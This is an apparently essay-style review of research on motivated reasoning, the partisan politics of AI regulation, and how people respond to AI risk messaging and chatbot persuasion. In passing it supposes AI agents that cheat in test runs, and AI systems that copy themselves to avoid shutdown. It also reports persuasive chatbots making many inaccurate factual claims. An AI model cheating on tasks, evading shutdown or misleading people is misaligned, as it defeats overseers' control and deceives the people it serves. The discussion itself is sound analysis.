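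Labels can also make groups seem further apart than they are. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) examined the supposed barriers to policy cooperation between people who work on AI's present problems and people who work on its long-term ones, and concluded that many of these barriers were plausibly not very strong.

If a researcher reports the 10% figure during the argument over the bill, readers may call her a doomer and assume she wants the ban, when she may only want companies to write clearer instructions.

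### Unwelcome findings and the standard of proof

People often demand more from evidence they dislike. Clark, Kerry and colleagues, in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (2025), report five experiments in which 7,040 American adults read short descriptions of research. Some descriptions came in two versions that differed only in their conclusion. For example, the description of a study of intolerance named liberals as the less tolerant group in one version and conservatives in the other.

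In the last experiment, participants whose own side came out as intolerant agreed more strongly that the sample was too small, that the writing was unclear and that data could never justify such claims. They also agreed more strongly with contradictory complaints, such as that the researchers were unintelligent and that they were using their high intelligence to manipulate people, or that the finding was preposterous and that it was old news. One complaint, that a committee should evaluate the findings before anyone spread them, came from a sabotage manual that the CIA declassified in 2008. Another dismissed the claim as "Extremist Pseudoscience", much as people use the word "doomer" to dismiss warnings about AI.

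These effects were on average more than twice as large among conservatives as among liberals. But liberals took more offence than conservatives did in the first experiment, so the results don't establish that one side is generally worse.

As in the death penalty experiment, prior beliefs could explain much of this. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they emphasize complaints about the writing, because swapping "liberals" and "conservatives" can't make a paragraph harder to understand. But the evidence on those complaints was among the least consistent. The second experiment found almost no effect on how clear people found the writing, and the last found only a negligible one for a study about mentors. The evidence that people deny that research could answer the question at all was more consistent, though those effects were often small.

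Questioning unwelcome results more than welcome ones can distort the evidence about AI even if nobody lies. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of runs, and the company that makes it tests it on 100 tasks. The result will fall below 5% by chance about 44% of the time. If the result is 5% or higher, the company's researchers suspect a fault in the test, make a small adjustment and run it again, stopping after three tests in total. This gives them an 82% chance of getting a result below 5%. A campaign group that does the same when its result is 5% or lower has a 77% chance of getting one above 5%. Each group publishes its final test, believing it has corrected an error, and the public sees two seemingly careful studies that contradict each other.

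Unwelcome findings may also affect how people respond to later studies. In the fourth experiment (3,222 participants), people reported slightly less trust in science in general after reading that their own side was intolerant.

### Experts who keep quiet or exaggerate

Controversy also affects which experts speak publicly. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think agents rarely cheat, 60 think they sometimes do, and 20 think they often do. The 60 in the middle expect both sides to attack them, so only six of them talk to journalists, while all 40 of the others do. The public then hears from 46 researchers, 87% of whom hold one of the two extreme views. The field appears to be split in two, though most researchers hold the middle view.

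There is some evidence that researchers want to discourage conclusions they dislike. Clark and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of American psychology professors about taboo conclusions in their field. Those who most wanted to discourage research into the conclusions also tended to believe they were false. This suggests that researchers face pressure, but the survey doesn't show how many give in to it. For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Jeff Clune, for example, recalls that admitting to worry once seemed dangerous for a career.

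Silence from academics would be especially harmful because politicians of both parties listen to them. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and asked them to rank seven groups by how important it was to hear from each. On AI's ethical and social effects, Democrats and Republicans both ranked academics and think tanks second on average. Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did.

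Other experts may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount their claims. A researcher who finds that agents cheat in 4% of runs has a reason to lead with a 10% figure if she expects sceptical readers to halve it. If readers notice the exaggeration, they will discount the next researcher's figure even more, which gives that researcher a stronger reason to exaggerate. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI researchers do this.

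### Political conflict and the choice of question

Politicians have limited time, and they may spend it on partisan disputes rather than new research findings. They may also avoid a question because it would cause a dispute. Idaho's legislature avoided one for this reason in 2019, when it considered a bill on algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

The bill's supporters argued that these tools could introduce racial bias, and the bill required proof that a tool was free of it. Opponents denied the bias existed, or called it a theoretical problem compared with the unfairness of the existing bail system. Others doubted that anyone could do the required check. The sponsor, a Republican, began to emphasise transparency instead. The legislature removed the proof requirement and then passed the bill unanimously.

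The legislators thus reached agreement by dropping the hardest technical question, which no one had answered. New information did make some difference. Some legislators who had opposed the bill were interested to hear a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union describe a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

In Illinois, conflict over AI hiring software began with a measure to collect evidence about it. In 2019 both parties supported a law that made companies tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required companies to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied only on AI to decide who got an in-person interview. These figures could help reveal whether the software was biased. The amendment passed, but some Republicans voted against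 it.

These cases are only indirect evidence that attention follows conflict. Jacobson and colleagues examined arguments and votes on four sets of measures that became law, but didn't track how much attention legislators paid to AI over time. Their survey also had a response rate of about 2%. Still, the same thing could easily happen with the bill on cheating: legislators could hold hearings while the vote was close, then lose interest, even if agents released a year later cheated far more often.

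### When a public dispute improves the answer

Controversy can also help researchers, because it brings money, scrutiny and rival hypotheses. Idaho's compromise gave the public access to all documents about the risk tools, with no exception for trade secrets, so anyone who still suspected bias could look for it. One of the law's main backers, the American Bail Coalition, represents companies that insure bail and would lose business if courts released more people without it. That gave the coalition a commercial motive, but the documents are equally useful to everyone. Jacobson and colleagues don't report whether anyone has used them to find a fault.

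A dispute over a similar tool, COMPAS, did produce a better technical answer. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from a county in Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled about 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica called this bias. The company behind COMPAS replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

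Researchers including Jon Kleinberg and Alexandra Chouldechova then proved that both sides could be right about the numbers. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can be fair in both senses. In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each. In both groups, 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 10% of those labelled low risk, so the labels mean the same for everyone.

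| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Share of people who don't reoffend but were labelled high risk | 32 of 50, or 64% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

Without the public argument, researchers might have taken much longer to notice that the two definitions conflict. Their proof also means that "free of bias", the phrase that caused trouble in Idaho, has no single meaning. Which kind of fairness courts should prefer depends on values, so the proof doesn't settle it. The dispute was productive partly because ProPublica published its data, so other people could check both claims.

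A fight over how often agents cheat could be useful in the same way. It might lead the company and the campaigners to pay for more tests and explain exactly which behaviour they count as cheating.

### How far has AI been politicised?

Two large surveys suggest that AI had not become a party issue in the United States by late 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national panel data from 2023 to 2025. Political ideology predicted people's views of climate scientists, and of scientists in general, much better than their views of AI scientists. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. Age mattered more than party, with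 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 giving that answer, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and over.

A study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and identified four sets of beliefs, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. These opinions aligned closely with existing party preferences.

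One possible explanation is that the parties have moved apart since the earlier surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same questions from mostly the same Americans in February and March and again in June and July. In the first survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points that fell to 22 in the second. The gap between the shares of each party that expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 7 points to 5. These changes are too small to mean much, but they give no sign that the parties were moving apart over those months.

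The wording of the questions explains much more, as two polls from September 2026 help to show. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, and *Trump and AI* (2026) is a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 |
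| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow, September 2026 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Approve of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 |

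The parties nearly agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree much more about what the government should do. The last row probably measures loyalty to Trump more than opinions about AI. State legislators gave similar answers in 2021 and 2022. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation. The difference is therefore not new, and it may not have grown steadily. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found some sign that it shrank between 2022 and 2023.

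Partisan disagreement about AI also depends on the subject. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected it to be bad for the environment. In the spring survey, 57% of each party expected it to have a positive effect on medical research. Americans already disagreed along party lines about workers and the environment, and their opinions about AI seem to follow the same divisions. Borwein and colleagues asked about the economy, so it makes sense that they found more disagreement than a survey about risk in general did.

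Values may contribute to these divisions. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022) and found that individualism, egalitarianism, caution about risk and distrust of technology were all important influences on attitudes to AI. But their statistical model assumed that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse, so they couldn't test which came first.

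Germany also seems divided over AI policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate.

Politicians are more divided than voters. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports that Republicans clearly prefer light regulation, despite exceptions such as Senator Josh Hawley, and that Trump has widened the gap between the parties. Outside the United States, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and describes AI's effect on work as a new subject of conflict between parties.

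Before the November 2026 midterm elections, voters had not settled on which party was better on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage. Two weeks later, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. The difference may come from the samples or the wording. Labow reported that 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said they could trust neither party to do a good job.

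Democrats still saw an opportunity and spent $4 million on ads about AI aimed at Republicans in key House races (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). They won both houses of Congress, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

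In the summer of 2026, 58% of Republican voters wanted more AI regulation than the government had provided, even though their leaders opposed strict rules. If AI is becoming a test of party loyalty, that figure should fall as Republicans in Congress keep opposing such rules. A growing gap between the parties on factual questions, such as how often AI agents cheat, would be a more worrying sign for research.

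## What makes people less defensive

People may dismiss AI risk because it threatens them or because they start from different premises. If the threat is the reason, making the subject less threatening should make them more willing to consider it. If their premises are the reason, good information should do more than reassurance. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on other subjects, and their results are also evidence for or against each explanation.

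### Reassurance before bad news

The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall. A threat to one part of their self-image should therefore hurt less if they have just been reminded of another part. To test this, experimenters have some participants write for a few minutes about a value they care about, such as friendship, while others write about one that matters little to them. Everyone then reads unwelcome evidence, for example about coffee or the death penalty. An essay about friendship contains no information about either topic, so if writing it changes how people read the evidence, their premises can't be the reason.

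This exercise, called self-affirmation, gave promising results at first. In 2000 David Sherman and colleagues found that it made coffee-drinking women more willing to accept an article linking caffeine to breast disease, and that same year Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues found that it made people more open to evidence against their own view of the death penalty. In 2015 Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled the health studies and found that self-affirmation raised acceptance of health messages by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 57th percentile, and had a somewhat larger effect on behaviour.

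Self-affirmation exercises, such as writing about friendship, have worked less well in politics. In 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues combined work from several research teams that had tried different versions on political attitudes, factual beliefs and conspiracy theories. The teams consistently found little effect. This counts against the idea that a fragile self-image explains much political disagreement, but other motives could still matter. For example, an engineer who is worried about his salary won't worry less after writing about friendship. Nobody seems to have tested self-affirmation on AI risk.

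### Fear and something to do about it

In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a campus map showing the health centre and were asked to work out when they could go. The more frightening booklets changed what students said about vaccination. But regardless of how frightening their booklet was, about 28% of those with the map got the injection, compared with 3% of those without it.

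Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed a theory in 1992 that would explain such results. According to the theory, people who hear about a danger ask whether it is serious and whether they can do anything about it. They act if they think they can, and otherwise try to get rid of the fear, for example by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. This could account for a good deal of dismissal of AI risk, because individuals have no protection against superintelligence comparable to a vaccine.

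The evidence supports only part of the theory. In a 2015 meta-analysis covering more than 27,000 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they told people what to do. They found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had used stricter criteria that left only a few experiments, and concluded that fear changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. So offering a workable remedy helps, but there is little evidence that people are driven into denial without one. Most of this research was also about health, where people usually accept that the danger exists.

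AI campaigners could tell listeners which bill is before their legislature and how to contact their representative. But research on solution aversion suggests that people may doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy, so campaigners should also propose one their listeners don't detest.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, tested whether people are less defensive about evidence of a problem when they find the proposed remedy more welcome. They gave 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England the same scientific information about climate change, but told only some of them that geoengineering might supplement limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Learning this reduced the disagreement between cultural groups over whether the science was valid. Those who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate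 change than a control group, contrary to a rival theory's prediction that news of a technical fix would make people complacent.

Because everyone received the same climate information, the experiment is good evidence that people judge science partly by what it seems to lead to. But as in the experiments on solution aversion, they may do this because they distrust the author rather than because they feel threatened.

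### Do corrections backfire?

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Many people concluded from this "backfire effect" that arguing with the other side only hardens its opinions.

The backfire effect turned out to be rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely, and found none. In an earlier version with 36 issues, only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and it did not when worded more simply (Poynter, 2016). Corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

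Collins, in *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, describes a later study in which Nyhan and Reifler worked with Wood and Porter and again found no backfire effect. Correcting Donald Trump's false statements made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier experiment with better measurements and also found no backfire effect. Neither frightening corrections nor corrections that restated the myth made people believe it more.

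Listing facts about AI to a sceptic is therefore unlikely to make them more sceptical. But the rarity of backfire doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because most motives wouldn't cause backfire. Erik's wish to feel safe kept his estimate of the risk below his colleague's, but each warning still raised it. Wood and Porter also corrected statements that people could look up, so their results may not apply to predictions about whether AI will cause human extinction, which nobody can check that way.

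### Conversations full of facts

Researchers can now test how information affects opinions by having AI models argue with thousands of people at once. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). That is more than political advertisements usually achieve. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success.

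*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of arguing in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches meant to lower people's resistance did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, in which the persuader appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. These results favour information over reassurance, although a machine may be bad at deep canvassing because it has no personal stories to exchange.

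A chatbot is also patient and never gloats, which might make it easier to agree with than a person, but this probably isn't its main advantage in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more, writing 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, which shouldn't have made it less patient or polite, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

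People who respond to information don't necessarily judge it well. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combination of settings produced about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. A model that has to produce that many claims may run out of true ones. The inaccuracy itself didn't seem to persuade anyone. Telling one model to invent facts made it no more convincing, and David Rand, who worked on that research and on Lin's, says "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

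The researchers had also told each model which side to take. A listener who knew this should have expected a long list of supporting facts whether or not that side was right, so the length of the list was no evidence that it was. Only the facts themselves could justify a change of mind, and few people can check 22 facts in a conversation of a few minutes.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes one possible defence, showing people a short warning before they talk to a persuasive chatbot. But a warning that makes people resist good arguments as much as bad ones would only make them more defensive. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the chatbot's arguments to find out whether the warning improves people's judgement.

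In everyday life, people also have to be willing to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for daily use. For some, it argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's by 0.36. In the eight-week group, 40% never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Experiments that pay people to discuss a subject therefore leave out much of the difficulty of persuading them, and would miss anyone who avoids thinking about AI risk by never discussing it.

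### Messages about AI risk

Few researchers have tested messages about AI risk itself, and several of those researchers want to win the public over. In the largest randomised test, by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If frightening news mainly produced denial, the headlines should have had the opposite effect. However, the increase was clear only on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

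In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking about concrete harms instead of extinction. They are campaigners who hope public anger about jobs and children will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a total of 18, and asked which message in each set would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst overall. The abstract says extinction came last in every demographic group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

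The survey measured preferences and had no control group, so it doesn't measure whether any message changed people's beliefs. Each theme had only three messages, and a single one about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid the subject of extinction because reminders of death make them cling to their existing beliefs, an idea called terror management theory. They acknowledge they haven't tested this for AI. The theory is in some doubt, since 21 laboratories in a project published in 2022 failed to reproduce one of its best-known results. People might also have ranked extinction low because they think it unlikely, or because they can't see how a petition would prevent it.

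*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares presented the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of existential risk from AI, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had known a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

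That is roughly what should happen if newcomers lacked information that experts had already heard. But the audience had chosen to attend, only about half of them answered both surveys, and there was no control group. Kestin raised counterarguments during the event, but newcomers still became considerably more confident after an hour of mostly listening to one advocate. A campaigner would count this as a success, but the newcomers' judgement improved only if 70% is closer to the truth than 50%.

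In a separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that experts' concern rose slightly after they read short texts on AI safety, but by too little to rule out chance. The experts who knew least about the subject were also the least concerned, so one might expect learning more to raise concern. The texts may have been too short to test that idea.

An experiment on other risks comes closer to testing Wiggins's suggestion that people are calm because they have never pictured a catastrophe. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote a story, with an AI's help, about how an event would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing about a cyberattack on satellites made the risk feel closer and raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations. Writing about cuts to science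 funding had just as large an effect on how close the risk felt, but raised support for funding by only 0.16 standard deviations. Neither writing task made people more dismissive on average. But losing satellite navigation is much less frightening than extinction, and people might push away a vivid picture of their children's deaths.

None of these studies measured whether people became better at judging AI risk. Researchers could test this by giving a randomly chosen group a briefing with the best arguments on both sides, asking everyone to forecast what AI will do over the next year, and scoring the forecasts. If the briefing made people more worried but their forecasts less accurate, it would help campaigners raise concern about AI without helping people judge the risk.

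### Checking one's own reasoning

Trying to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. They asked some students to be as objective as a judge, which made little difference. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. These students no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their opinions didn't move apart.

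An engineer who reads that an AI system passed a safety test could ask whether he would trust the same test if the system had failed. This technique, called considering the opposite, could lead him to overcorrect, because even an unbiased reader has some reason to doubt a surprising result.

The evidence on arguing the other side's case is less encouraging. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random, and reported in 2022 that debaters came to believe more strongly in their assigned side. A sceptic who argues the best case for AI risk may therefore become less sceptical even if he was right.

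How people consider an opposing view also seems to matter. In experiments with over 2,700 participants, Rhia Catapano and colleagues found in 2019 that listing arguments for an opposing view changed people's minds less when they imagined themselves as someone who held it. This is probably because the imagined person's values felt foreign to them. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, participants learned to state each other's best arguments and came to understand what they disagreed about, but their views hardly moved.

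People who say in advance what would change their minds find it harder to change their standards later. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for police chief. When the male applicant was streetwise, people thought experience on the streets mattered more, and when he was well educated, they thought education mattered more. This bias disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

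Scientists make a similar commitment when they register a trial's main outcome before collecting data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart disease trials published before registration became compulsory in 2000 found a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. For AI risk, the commitment has to be specific, because a sceptic who promises to worry "if AI gets much better" can later decide that it hasn't.

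### From a dismissal to a checkable question

Suppose Julia mentions AI risk to her brother Karl, who laughs and says it's science fiction because people can always pull the plug. She asks whether he means that no AI will ever be able to avoid a shutdown, or only that today's systems can't. If she told him instead that he was afraid to think about it, he would deny it, and neither of them could check whether it was true.

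Karl says that today's AI systems can't copy themselves to other computers and avoid being shut down, and he doubts that any will be able to soon. Julia suggests they each estimate the chance that METR will report, by the end of 2028, that an AI system could do this. Karl says 5% and Julia says 30%. When she asks what he would think if it happened, he says he would raise his estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction from 1% to 5%.

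Karl then asks Julia what she would think if METR didn't report such a system, which she hasn't considered. She puts the risk at 20% now and would raise it to 35% if METR did report one. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 14% if there is no such report, since 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 13.6 is about 20. By the same arithmetic, Karl would have to lower his only to about 0.8%.

Karl may still have laughed because the subject frightens him, and Julia may still enjoy being the one who warns. They write down the question, the date and their estimates for each outcome, and agree to use METR's published reports to settle it.
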